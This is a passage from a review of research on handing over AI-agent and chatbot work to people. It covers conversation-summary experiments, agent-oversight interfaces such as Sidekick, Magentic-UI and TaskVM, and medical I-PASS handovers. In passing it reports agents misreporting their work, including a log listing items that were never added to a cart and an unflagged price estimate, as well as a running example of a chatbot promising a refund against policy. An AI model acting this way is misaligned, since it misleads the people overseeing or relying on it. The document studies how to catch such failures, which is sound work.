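Yamashita and Higashinaka recommend the last five messages, partly because copying them takes almost no computing. This suits short chats. Five messages make up more than half of a nine-message conversation and almost a third of a 17-message one, so the receivers given this version had read a large part of the record. But if the shop's chatbot promised the refund and then spent eight messages on the delivery address, the last five messages would omit the promise, which is what the employee most needs to know about.

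### From casual chat to customer service

The shortness of the chats is one of several reasons to be careful with these results. Another is that people can join a casual chat with little context. Receivers who read only the last message got six error labels, because one can usually respond to a remark about heating costs without knowing how the subject came up. But an employee who saw only "so when will I get it?" couldn't tell whether the customer meant the replacement or the money. Casual chat also doesn't require receivers to check actions in other software or follow a policy.

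The original chats were between two humans and hadn't gone wrong. A chatbot often hands over because it has misunderstood the customer, so its last five messages may be the least informative part of the record. If all five were failed attempts to open the refund tool, for example, they would look thorough, but the operator would learn little from them.

The handoff was also simulated. The partner was another crowd-worker who had read the conversation a few minutes earlier and had no stake in it. A real customer remembers what the chatbot promised and may have waited in a queue, so they would probably tolerate less repetition than the ratings imply.

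People wrote the abstractive summaries, and others checked their quality. Machine-written summaries can omit or invent facts, so the experiment shows roughly what a good abstractive summary can do. It also suggests that even a correct summary should come with the customer's last message.

Three minutes is also a long time to read the equivalent of perhaps 200 English words. With that much time, receivers who saw the full history did about as well on fit with the context as those who saw the last five messages, though not on consistency. Shortening the record should matter more when the receiver has less time.

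### When there is little time to read

A later experiment, in *対話要約の種別が対話の引継ぎに及ぼす影響の調査* (山下 and 東中, 2025), used 50 excerpts from recordings of everyday Japanese conversation. Crowd-workers had only three seconds to read one version of an excerpt, because operators in earlier trials had been told to speak within about that time after taking over. The crowd-workers then wrote the next remark for one of the speakers and rated how demanding the task had been. Other crowd-workers, who could see the full excerpt, judged the remark.

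The prose summaries were abstractive, as in the earlier experiment. The new format was a dialogue summary, which rewrites a long conversation as a short one and keeps the speakers' names and manner of speaking. The researchers kept the prose and dialogue versions to similar lengths, about a quarter that of the original conversation, which removes one weakness of the earlier comparison.

| What the receiver read for three seconds | Receiver's sense of having succeeded | Remark fits the context | Remark sounds like the speaker |
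|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, one summary of the whole excerpt | 2.74 | 2.40 | 2.70 |
| Prose, one summary for each exchange | 2.59 | 2.66 | 2.85 |
| Dialogue summary | 2.95 | 2.99 | 3.42 |
| Copied messages | 3.14 | 2.70 | 3.31 |
| Keywords | 2.18 | 1.99 | 2.68 |
| Full excerpt | 2.53 | 2.62 | 3.34 |

Receivers who read the dialogue summary wrote remarks that fitted the context significantly better than those of every other group. But receivers who read copied messages felt most successful and reported the least effort and frustration. As in the earlier experiment, receivers were poor judges of how well they had been prepared.

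One excerpt shows how the formats can mislead people. Two people are planning who should speak at a student seminar's event, and one says he can only say stiff, formal things. A receiver with the dialogue summary offered to handle the formal remarks, which scored 4.5 for fit. One with the overall prose summary hoped that the seminar's discussion would go well, which scored 1.5. A receiver with the keywords saw the words for "party organiser" and wrote as if he held that job and had picked the restaurant. An employee who sees "replacement" and "refund" side by side could likewise turn them into a plausible story.

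None of the formats worked well at this speed. The best average rating for fit was just under three out of five, so an employee who must reply within three seconds will often reply badly whichever format they see. A short holding message would give them time to read, and would be more honest than blaming a bad connection, as the operator did.

The same research group has also tested summaries in real handoffs from a language model. For four weeks in late 2024, 山下, 望月 and colleagues (2026), in *複数人同時対話における引継ぎのための抽象型の対話形式の対話要約の実証*, ran talking robots in a Japanese attraction that is part aquarium and part zoo. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o generated both the robots' replies and the summaries. One operator in another room watched either four or six robots and took over when a robot couldn't answer, had misheard or was stuck. On any given day, the operator's screen showed either dialogue summaries,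 prose summaries or the raw history.

The best format depended on the workload. With four robots, the operators rated the prose summaries most useful and the dialogue summaries least useful. With six, they rated the dialogue summaries most useful and least frustrating, and the prose summaries least useful and most frustrating. The raw history was in between each time. The researchers suggest that an operator with four robots had time to watch the video and used the prose as a quick reminder of the topic, whereas an operator with six relied on the text to find out who had said what. This fits an earlier trial by the group, in which each operator had only three robots and the two kinds of summary got similar ratings.

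In one example, the speech recogniser turned a visitor's words into "hidden bear road", and the robot guessed that the visitor meant a clownfish, whose Japanese name sounds similar. The dialogue summary kept both the phrase and the guess, but the prose summary mentioned only the clownfish, so an operator reading it couldn't tell that the robot had guessed. This is a reason to keep the customer's own wording in customer service summaries wherever the chatbot had to interpret it.

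The reversal needs a second study before anyone relies on it. Only four operators handled the 654 takeovers, and each format had only four or five days at each workload, so differences between formats could partly reflect who was working. The conversations were also very short, with raw histories of around 100 characters, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. The operators rated the visitors' satisfaction themselves, so the visitors' own opinions are unknown.

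A search found no experiments in which real service employees take over from a language-model chatbot while researchers measure their reading time, handling time or errors. The closest study is *テキストカウンセリングにおける対話引き継ぎのための対話要約* (内山 and 稲葉, 2025), which is about counselling by text. It proposes a dialogue summary that ends with the final turn, for cases where a client confides something too serious for an AI counsellor. Human counsellors and language models replied using several summary formats, and the researchers measured the quality of the replies and how long the handoff took. A similar experiment with refunds and deliveries would quantify r, which ratings of usefulness can't do.

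Until then, a shop has to combine findings from different settings. A reasonable screen for the employee would show the customer's last message at the top, then a short list of task facts with any missing ones marked, then a dialogue summary that includes every promise. The full transcript would be one click away. Each part has some support in these experiments, but nobody has tested them together, and reading all four could take more time than it saves.

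### Operators who did not step in

A summary helps only if the operator takes over. Kawai, Lala and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting*, with a spoken system that acts as a good listener. The user talks about a topic such as a recent holiday, and an animated character responds with short questions and sympathetic remarks. A remote operator can hear the user, see them on video, and press a button to speak through the character.

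In pilot tests, the researchers asked operators to take over whenever they felt the user had lost interest or the conversation was breaking down. Nearly half never did, even during long silences. Users rated this version no better than the system on its own. These operators had followed the conversation live and had almost nothing to catch up on, so the effort of catching up can't explain why they stayed out.

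The researchers then added prompts, which work a little like the takeover requests in automated cars. The operator's screen showed a message, with the reason, when any of these things happened:

- the user was silent for more than four seconds
- the user gave two very short replies in a row
- the system gave three stock replies in a row, such as "I see"
- four replies in a row contained neither an emotional response nor a follow-up question

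One experiment compared three groups of 20 students. For eight minutes, each student talked to an automatic system, a human operator, or the automatic system with an operator who stepped in when prompted. The fully human version got the highest ratings on all measures. The mixed version was rated significantly higher than the automatic one on empathy and on interest in the conversation, but not on naturalness, timing or overall satisfaction.

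That improvement took very little human effort. The operator stepped in between 0 and 14 times per conversation, with a median of 4.5, and spoke for an average of about 18.5 seconds of the eight minutes. Of the 16 users who experienced a takeover, 12 agreed that takeovers had improved the conversation and 11 thought the number of takeovers was about right. Conversations with more takeovers got slightly lower ratings, probably because conversations that are going badly trigger more prompts.

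The experiment didn't test whether prompts make passive operators step in. The mixed version had a single operator, who knew the purpose of the study and had instructions to take over when prompted and at no other time. The pilot operators were different people who had to decide for themselves when to take over. A fair test would let similar operators all make that decision themselves and show prompts to only half of them.

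Kawai and colleagues suggest that the pilot operators may have stayed silent because they were new to the system, felt it was rude to interrupt, or couldn't tell when they were needed. The researchers didn't test these explanations. Operators who don't recognise a breakdown need a better alert, while those who recognise it but hesitate to interrupt need permission, and perhaps a script for their first sentence.

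Long silences are hard to miss, so the pilot operators probably heard them, but they may have assumed the user was thinking. A prompt alerts the operator to the breakdown and also makes stepping in part of the job instead of an intrusion. The improvement after the prompts therefore can't show whether the pilot operators had failed to recognize breakdowns or had been reluctant to intrude.

A simple experiment could show whether operators stay out of a troubled conversation because they don't notice the trouble or because they are reluctant to take over. Operators would press a private button whenever they thought a conversation was in trouble, and a different button to take over. They were failing to notice if they rarely pressed the first button, and reluctant if they pressed it often but still stayed out.

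A supervisor who watches a shop's chatbot promise a refund may not step in because they don't know that the promise breaks policy. An alert that compares the chatbot's promises with the policy would help. Or the supervisor may know but hold back because stepping in means contradicting the shop in front of the customer. Another alert would do little then, because the supervisor needs the authority to honour the promise or a clear rule for withdrawing it.

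## Experiments on users who return to a software agent's unfinished work

People who give a task to a software agent rarely watch it from start to finish. In interviews for *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), a study of short waits for agents, 11 of 12 people said they switched to another work task while the agent ran. Ten of the 12 also said they often watched it to catch mistakes, which felt like wasted effort. Those who switched were often away for longer than they had intended. When users return, they have to remember what they asked for and find out what the agent has done since.

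### Memory for interrupted work

The memory-for-goals account, which the psychologists Altmann and Trafton published in 2002, explains how people remember unfinished goals. It treats each goal as a memory with a level of activation, which falls when someone sets the goal aside. In Hapuarachchi and Edwards' summary, the memory fades unless something in the environment cues it.

What the person sees on returning therefore matters. The user whose worksheet generator lost line breaks comes back from a meeting to a message that the agent has finished. That message is a poor cue because it would not remind the user that the exported PDF also needed fixing. The original request, shown next to the message, would be a better cue.

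Parnin and Rugaber (2009) studied 10,000 recorded programming sessions. Programmers rarely started editing within a minute of returning to their work, and usually moved around the code and searched for context first. If the first edit counts as the first useful action, their resumption lag was usually more than a minute. Resumption lag may understate the harm of an interruption. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) found that interrupted people keep up by working faster, but with more stress, frustration and effort, so a company that measured only finishing times would miss part of the harm.

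These programmers were resuming their own work. A user who returns to an agent's work once knew the goal, but the agent has since changed the files. The employee who receives the damaged order never knew the goal, so no cue can remind them of it. Without a good summary, both would probably need longer than the programmers did.

A cue can also bring back an outdated understanding of the work. Hapuarachchi and Edwards give each of an agent's tasks a fixed place, such as a room in the game Minecraft, hoping that returning there will remind users what they meant to do. They acknowledge that the evidence is mixed. People recall material better in the environment where they learned it, but walking through a doorway can make them forget, and in one experiment returning to the original room didn't restore the memory. They also warn that a familiar place may make users feel they understand work they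 haven't checked.

### The Sidekick experiment

Chang and colleagues tested whether better feedback helps people who do other work while an agent runs. Their 30 participants played a teaching assistant with two jobs. The main job was to solve arithmetic problems, such as adding two-digit numbers. The other was to copy students' scores from a reference table into a spreadsheet, which a computer-use agent could do for them. The researchers told the agent to fill three columns of 16 cells each, and to introduce two random errors into each column after filling it.

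Each participant completed eight sessions of eight minutes. In the first and last, they did both jobs themselves. In the other six, they worked with the agent and used each of these kinds of feedback twice, in varying order:

- **Chat:** the agent's messages appeared in an ordinary chat window behind the arithmetic problems.
- **Peripheral text:** participants also had a small window that stayed visible and summarized the agent's current activity in text.
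- **Sidekick:** the small window also had a thumbnail of the agent's screen and a colour signal, and participants saw a replay when they returned to the agent.

The colours depend on a second AI model, which compares screenshots from before and after each action and judges whether the action did what it was meant to. The window is green while things go well. It turns yellow after more than three failed actions in a row, orange after more than six and red after more than eight. At red, Sidekick pauses the agent until the user steps in.

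When the user returns, Sidekick pauses the agent again and summarizes what it did while they were away. A voice describes the actions while the matching screenshots appear, with the clicks and typing marked. After the replay, colours on the screen distinguish recent actions from earlier ones.

Participants earned one point for each correct arithmetic answer and lost one point for each wrong answer. For each spreadsheet cell, they earned three points if it was correct, lost 12 if it was wrong, and scored nothing if it was blank. In pilot tests, smaller penalties led people to overlook the agent's errors, while larger penalties discouraged them from using it.

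| Feedback | Errors left in the spreadsheet | Spreadsheet score | Total score | Seconds of monitoring per switch | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2.51 | 78.9 | 148.3 | 12.8 | 53.0 |
| Peripheral text | 2.32 | 68.9 | 138.9 | 10.5 | 56.5 |
| Sidekick | 1.31 | 98.4 | 162.6 | 8.6 | 54.1 |

With Sidekick, participants left about half as many errors as with either alternative, and both differences were significant. They switched to the agent about 12 or 13 times per session with each type of feedback, and monitoring time did not differ significantly. Workload was also similar across the three. When participants did both jobs themselves, they reported a higher workload of 63.8 and scored about 115 points in total.

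Participants scored 14 points more in total with Sidekick than with plain chat, but the difference was not significant (p = .079). Lower arithmetic scores may explain why. Subtracting the spreadsheet score from the total leaves about 69 points from arithmetic with chat and 64 with Sidekick. That difference wasn't significant either, but it cancelled about a quarter of the gain on the spreadsheet. One participant said Sidekick had too many things going on and that a simple colour cue on demand would have been better.

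The spreadsheet gain depends heavily on the scoring rule, which deducts 12 points per error. Participants left 1.2 fewer errors with Sidekick than with chat, which accounts for about 14 of the 20 extra points. The error count is therefore a better guide than the score to how Sidekick might perform elsewhere.

It is also unclear which part of Sidekick helped, because participants always got the replay and the warning colours together, along with the thumbnails and the automatic pause. In interviews, 21 participants said the colours showed the agent's state clearly and let them step in on time. But two wrong cells in a column might not have changed the colour, since yellow requires more than three failed actions in a row. The colours seem better suited to revealing a stuck agent, and the replay to revealing a wrong entry in an otherwise smooth run. Testing each feature alone would show which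 ones help. This matters for customer service because an employee who gets a case from a queue could still use a replay, but it would be too late for a warning colour to bring them in early.

Participants scored ten points lower on the spreadsheet with peripheral text than with chat, even though they left slightly fewer errors. If the error count equals the number of wrong cells, the scoring rule implies about 36 correct cells out of 48 with chat and 32 with peripheral text. The missing points would then come from blank cells, which participants may have left because they didn't notice that the agent had stalled. This is only an inference from averages, and the gap in scores could be due to chance.

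Participants' comments fit that explanation, though. The peripheral text window never changed colour, and one participant said this "made it seem everything was fine". Another found it impossible to calculate and read the text at the same time. People may rely on a window that is always there and always looks the same instead of making the checks they otherwise would. Hapuarachchi and Edwards noticed a related problem in their own tool, where a label still read "working" after the agent had finished. They now treat a status label as a hint about where to look and rely on the agent's output to find out what happened.

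In the damaged-order case, colour signals would not flag the chatbot's refund promise, because the signals mark failed actions and the chatbot sent its message successfully. The chat would be green like the others, so a supervisor would have no reason to open it.

The task was also easier than most handoffs because the goal never changed and participants could check any cell against the reference table. The researchers measured how long people monitored the agent but not how long they took to understand its work when they returned, so the results don't include a resumption lag.

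### Reading the agent's record

Users of a web agent often have to judge its work without a reference table. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Magentic-UI, a research system whose users can edit the agent's plan, approve risky actions and take over its browser at any time. In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

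| Task | Attempts that ended with a wrong result |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out the savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

Being able to take over the browser doesn't help users much if they don't know that something is wrong. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Only three of the six users noticed, and none of those three got the right answer. In the failed pizza attempt, the user believed the log, which listed three items as added, but the cart contained only two.

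Participants liked having summaries and screenshots when they came back to a running task, but nine of the 12 complained that the record was too long, repetitive or poorly organized. One said that after missing a point "it's hard for me to go back". Several wanted to return to the step where the error occurred, change it and let the agent continue from there.

The second study compared shorter records. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether an agent's finished answers were right. The researchers made three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a specification that listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed.

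| Summary | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Linked text | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

Each format had its own tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so the tasks may explain some of these differences. The times also include thinking aloud and writing down reasons. The participants' explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A handoff summary that lists sensible steps could mislead an employee in the same way.

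Participants particularly liked the list of assumptions. In the damaged-order case, the list might include "assumed that policy allows a refund as well as a replacement", which would direct the employee straight to the unresolved question. Such a list only works if the system can identify its own assumptions, whereas in this study people wrote the lists.

For the last study, the researchers built an interface around the specification. The 12 participants found errors faster with it than with the original display, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. In the cost model, the new interface reduced the time part of r, the reconstruction cost, but not the receiver's error rate, so it isn't much of an improvement when the stakes are high.

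In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) measured how long people take to find facts in an agent's trajectory, the record of its work. An agent worked on two research tasks, one of which was training an image classifier. Eight participants then answered 14 or 15 questions about each trajectory, such as which files the agent had produced and how it had spent its time. They read one trajectory in the agent's standard dashboard and the other in the researchers' new interface, which visually separates reasoning, tool calls and results.

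Participants averaged 145 seconds per question with the dashboard and 90 seconds with the new interface. Their accuracy rose from 80% to 93%, though one participant's score of 50% with the dashboard widened that gap. At these speeds, answering all the questions about one trajectory would take about 35 minutes with the dashboard and 22 minutes with the new interface, even though participants learned from the quiz where to look.

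These are some of the few direct measurements of how hard it is to read the work of someone else's agent, but the sample was small and homogeneous. Participants could also answer every question by finding information, without deciding what should happen next, so the study covers the first part of situation awareness, perceiving what is present, much better than the rest.

Programmers can run an agent's code, but the usual checks may not reveal a fault. In the experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants used a coding agent to write one function at a time. Some of the agent's code was correct, some had a blatant defect that made the visible checks fail, and some had a silent defect that passed them. Participants could read and edit the code, try their own inputs and question the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarizes a controlled study of this kind, in which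 36 participants were confident even as they missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose the particular fault. Reporting "all tests passed" in a handoff summary is therefore of little use unless the receiver also learns what the tests don't cover.

### When users step in

Users also take over when nothing has gone wrong. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, studied professional designers who shared a canvas in the design program Figma with an agent. In the first study, with ten designers, the agent couldn't distinguish their edits from its own and sometimes reversed them. Designers who experienced this stopped intervening while the agent worked. The researchers then built CLEO, an agent that tracks who changed what and updates its plan when a designer's edit calls for it.

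Twelve designers used CLEO and made 255 requests. They often did several things during one request, so the shares in the table overlap.

| What the designer did while the agent worked | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Watched it | 70% |
| Left it alone and did something else | 69% |
| Worked on the design at the same time | 34% |
| Gave it new instructions or another task | 27% |
| Stopped it | 7% |

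The researchers later showed the designers recordings of their sessions and asked why they had acted as they did. Designers left the agent alone when they knew what it could do and their own work was much more important. If they didn't know what it could do, they watched, often to the end, even when they saw a reason to intervene.

Designers redirected the agent by voice when they had other work of similar or somewhat greater importance, found the change easy to explain, and expected the agent to understand. They joined in when they had no other work and found it easier to make the change than to describe it, as when adjusting the spacing between elements. They stopped the agent when they thought it couldn't do the task or when they didn't know how else to intervene.

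Designers acted in 15% of requests because the agent's work was poor and in 11% because it had misread the request. They also acted because they wanted to use part of the result early (15%), had thought of another task for the agent (15%) or were ready to refine details (10%). Someone who steps in for one of these other reasons needs to know which parts are finished and which the agent will still change, rather than what failed.

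Some designers noticed a problem and did nothing, because they were busy and correcting the agent felt like a burden. Some of the passive operators that Kawai and colleagues studied may have had the same reasons, in addition to those the researchers suggested. However, the designers gave their reasons in interviews afterwards, and the study didn't compare the quality of designs made in different ways.

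*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found similar reasons for stepping in during web tasks. Users intervened when the agent clicked the wrong thing, acted too early, got stuck in a loop or couldn't handle a complicated site. They also intervened because their own instructions had been incomplete. Someone who asks an agent to buy toothpaste may not mention a brand until they see it choose one they don't like. Even a verbatim copy of the original request then no longer states the full goal, so a handoff summary should include preferences the user added along the way.

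Researchers have built agents that make it easier for users and agents to share a task. According to Son and colleagues, CowPilot lets users take control of a web task and gives the agent a record of their actions when it resumes. They describe Cocoa as letting users divide the steps with the agent in advance and revise the plan and partial results as it works. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite studies of both systems, and of Magentic-UI, as evidence that agents perform better with human involvement than alone. They also note that Cocoa's users spent more time inspecting output than on any other interaction. Users can therefore get a better final result but still put a lot of effort into reconstructing what the agent did.

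### Keeping the state of the task visible

An agent can maintain a current description of the task from the start instead of summarizing a long record later. Calm Agent, the design framework by Jin and colleagues, gives each task a persistent representation of its goal, constraints, observed state, available actions and history. Users can change the goal in words, use a control such as a pause button, or check the state. All three work on the same representation, and the agent updates the state and history as it goes, so a returning user doesn't have to piece the task together from old messages.

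For the damaged order, the representation might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | An undamaged item and, since the second message, money back |
| Constraints | The refund policy |
| State | Identity verified; replacement ordered; refund payment unconfirmed |
| Available actions | Check the payment; approve or decline the refund |
| History | The messages, the failed refund call and the promise |

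Jin and colleagues want the display to show uncertainty when the agent can't establish the current state, and the refund requires this. But the promise goes in the history, where an employee may not look. Listing it under the constraints would be safer, since it limits what the employee can now say to the customer.

Their prototype, Orvlet, runs tasks in a background browser and shows them as small cards at the edge of the screen. Its example tasks are playing music, showing clocks and a countdown, checking a software project's popularity and comparing share prices. Jin and colleagues report no user evaluation. The example tasks would also be a weak test of the idea, because they leave a returning user with very little to reconstruct.

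Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea with users in *Task-State Governance*. Their system, TaskVM, shows the value the user wants for each item, the facts the agent must not change, and what the applications currently display. For instance, if a user postpones a meeting, the calendar entry and the announcement must change but a flight booking must stay the same. A separate checker looks at fresh screenshots before the system marks the task as complete. TaskVM also tells users which actions they can undo, which they can only counteract, and which are final.

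Thirty-seven people, most of them with little experience of such agents, used both TaskVM and an ordinary chat interface. The agent's work was prerecorded, so its steps and mistakes were the same in both. At some point the situation changed, for example because a simulated colleague edited a record, and participants had to correct some fields without changing others.

In some trials, participants also answered three questions about the state of the task. They got 85% right with TaskVM and 73% with chat, but only eight people provided data for both interfaces, so this difference could easily be due to chance. Participants were often overconfident with both interfaces. Their confidence averaged about 70%, but they got all three questions right only 57% of the time with TaskVM and 45% with chat.

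The median intervention took 85 seconds with TaskVM and 66 seconds with chat, though the difference wasn't statistically reliable. With each interface, only 12 of 35 scored interventions met the requirements at the first check, and 18 of 35 met them by the end of the trial.

The two interfaces had identical success rates, but nobody succeeded with both. By the end of the trial, 18 people had succeeded only with TaskVM, 18 only with chat, and one with neither. Yang and colleagues attribute this to differences in how individuals intervened, but if some people were simply better at intervening, they should have succeeded with both. Even if success with one interface were unrelated to success with the other, about nine of the 37 would have succeeded with both. The way the researchers paired or scripted the tasks seems a likelier cause. The matching rates are therefore not evidence that the interfaces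 work equally well, and Yang and colleagues don't claim that they are.

Participants nevertheless trusted TaskVM more (5.5 against 4.4 on a seven-point scale) and felt better able to correct or redirect the agent (5.6 against 4.6). Eleven used its rollback function, while only two reset anything with chat. The increase in trust is welcome if the display helps people to intervene, but this experiment can't show that it does. Like the Japanese operators' ratings of their own messages, these scores are opinions, and they are a poor substitute for checking what participants did.

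No one seems to have published an experiment that stopped a coding agent halfway through a task, gave the files to a person and measured how long that person took to finish the task correctly. KC and Budathoki did something similar, but had another coding agent take over instead of a person. Hapuarachchi and Edwards plan a study in which people return to several small projects after a short break and again the next day. Some of the agents will have asked a question, made an incomplete fix or changed something unexpected.

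Participants in that study will pass only if they can say what each task was for, describe what the agent has changed and choose a sensible next instruction. The researchers will count unsafe instructions separately, so that fast but wrong answers don't look like success. A shop could test its employees the same way. For the damaged order, they would have to say that the customer now wants money back as well, find out whether the refund went through, and choose a reply that takes the chatbot's promise into account.

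## Evidence from medicine on structured handovers and AI patient intake

When a hospital shift ends, one doctor passes each patient to another in a handover. The new doctor must find out what is wrong, what colleagues have tried and which results are still to come, which is much the same job as the shop employee's. Medicine is useful here because hospital studies have counted the mistakes and injuries that follow handovers, while the experiments on operators and users of software agents measured ratings, time and correct judgements.

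### The I-PASS format

I-PASS is a fixed format for a handover, and the name stands for its five parts.

| Part | What it contains | In the damaged-order case |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | Needs care: a retry could pay the customer twice |
| Patient summary | What led to admission, what has happened since, current assessment and plans | Item arrived broken; replacement ordered; refund promised; refund tool failed |
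| Action list | What the next doctor has to do | Find out whether the money moved; check the policy |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What may go wrong, and what to do then | If the customer asks for a payment date, give none until someone has checked |
| Synthesis by receiver | The next doctor restates the case | The employee restates the case before replying |

A doctor with no tasks to pass on is supposed to say "nothing to do", because an empty space could also mean that the doctor forgot.

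The handoff packages that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* and TechTarget recommend include neither a contingency plan nor a synthesis. A contingency plan covers what will probably happen next, which is the part of situation awareness that a list of past actions leaves out.

During the synthesis, the outgoing doctor hears what the colleague has understood and can correct it while both are still there. Similarly, if the shop's employee said "so I just need to send the refund again", anyone who knew the case would correct them. Even a good written summary doesn't allow this check, because it shows only what the sender knows.

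### Errors before and after I-PASS

In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), Starmer, Spector and colleagues introduced I-PASS among residents (doctors in specialist training) on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. Each hospital recorded errors for six months, spent six months introducing the format, and then recorded errors during the same six months of the following year. Research nurses searched patients' records and collected reports from staff. Two doctors, who did not know which period an incident came from, then decided whether it was an error and whether it had harmed the patient.

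| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Harm that better care could have prevented | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that it could not have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Errors with medication | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Across 10,740 admissions, errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, and neither change is likely to be due to chance. Medication errors, which made up almost half of all errors at the start, did not fall significantly. This is plausible because a doctor who understands the case is more likely to look for the right illness but can still enter the wrong dose.

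The spoken handover took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before, and residents spent about as much time with patients and at the computer as before. The format therefore seems to have reduced errors in reconstructing the patient's situation without adding to the time spent.

All nine hospitals adopted I-PASS, so the study had no comparison group, and anything else that made the wards safer could have contributed to the improvement. Starmer and colleagues point out that unpreventable harm stayed level. This makes it less likely that the later patients were healthier, or that the nurses, who knew which period they were in, recorded fewer problems. It doesn't rule out the effect of another safety programme, which would also have reduced only preventable harm.

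The results also varied between hospitals, with errors falling significantly at six of the nine. At one, they dropped from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions, and without that hospital the overall reduction would have been about 17%. At two others they rose, though perhaps by chance. Handovers became more complete at all nine, so a complete handover evidently doesn't always prevent errors.

I-PASS also came with a two-hour workshop, an hour of role play, a computer module, a publicity campaign, and senior doctors who watched handovers and gave feedback. Residents at every hospital restated cases more often afterwards, but the study can't show whether the restating helped more than the action lists or the training.

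### Keeping the format in use

Later studies tend to examine whether staff stick to the format, which is easier to measure than harm. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, analysed 705 electronic handovers. After 18 months, eight of nine elements were still better than before the intervention, but the rates of readmission and of complications such as urinary tract infections had not changed significantly. Many things besides handovers affect those rates, so the study could have missed a real benefit.

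*Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit* (2026) reports that handovers improved in every part of the format at a Sudanese teaching hospital, again without a comparison group. *From Emails to EMR* (2025) describes palliative care staff at a cancer centre who replaced emails with I-PASS notes in the medical record. The staff estimated that a handover now took 1.7 minutes per patient instead of 3.0, and found the notes more accurate and less repetitive. These results are the staff's own opinions, and most of them had said beforehand that they wanted a change.

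Compliance with I-PASS is a recurring problem. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) attributes the 2014 improvement to very high engagement among the residents. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* (2020) calls maintaining compliance the format's most evident limitation. It cites a 2016 study by Clarke and colleagues, in which an electronic tool raised compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (2025) leaves open whether experienced physicians would keep using I-PASS as residents did.

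People may not notice when their own handovers fall short. According to *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback* (2026), staff who move patients from the operating room to intensive care follow their checklists inconsistently, and trainees may be unaware of what they leave out. Similarly, the Japanese receivers overrated their own messages.

Software can fill in every field of a form every time, which would solve the compliance problem for the written parts, but what it writes may still be wrong.

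### Handover notes written by language models

*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested software that wrote notes for patients moving from the emergency department to a ward at a New York hospital. People made the handover and the software only wrote the notes. Fixed rules copied in test results, vital signs and medication. A version of Meta's Llama 2 that the researchers had trained on about 1,500 past cases wrote the history, possible diagnoses and plans.

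Three emergency physicians then rated the software's note and the original physician's note for each of 50 patients. They scored safety from one (a threat to life) to five (no risk to the patient).

| Average rating out of five | Model's notes | Physicians' notes |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Completeness | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Readability | 4.00 | 4.64 |
| Correctness | 4.52 | 4.90 |
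| Patient safety | 4.06 | 4.50 |

The raters judged safety as if nobody would edit the notes, and they found no threat to life. But they gave the model's notes a low score of two for the danger from missing information in 8.7% of ratings, and for the danger from faulty logic in 7.3%. Physicians' notes never scored that low on either. Invented facts were rare and carried little risk.

Automatic scoring gave the opposite result, ranking the model's notes above the physicians', so a hospital that relied on it would have chosen the worse notes. A note scores higher the more it overlaps with a reference note and the source documents. Physicians wrote more concisely, used jargon, and included things they knew that were not in the record.

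The ratings also have a weakness, because the same three physicians had helped correct the notes that the model learned from, and the paper doesn't describe hiding which notes were the model's. Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) used a safer design in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*. Emergency physicians compared one-sentence summaries of 99 cases without knowing who or what had written them. Llama 2 is also long out of date, and Hartman and colleagues used a small version because the hospital's hardware couldn't run anything larger.

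Omissions remain more common than inventions in later work. *OmitEHR* (2026) cites a review of 147 AI-generated chart summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and five invented statements. The difference was much smaller in GPT-4's emergency department summaries, where 47% omitted something and 42% contained an invention. Those percentages come from Williams and colleagues, apparently from the final version of *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries* (2024), which had GPT-4 and an older model summarize 100 visits. Physicians also omit things, as their completeness rating in New York suggests, so these counts can't show whether the AI summaries were worse than a busy doctor's.

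### An AI system that takes the patient's history

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* tested AI intake with g-AMIE (guardrailed AMIE). The system asks about the patient's symptoms and history, then asks further questions to narrow the possible diagnoses. A separate AI agent checks each reply and rewrites it if it contains individual medical advice. At the end, g-AMIE repeats its summary to the patient and asks for corrections.

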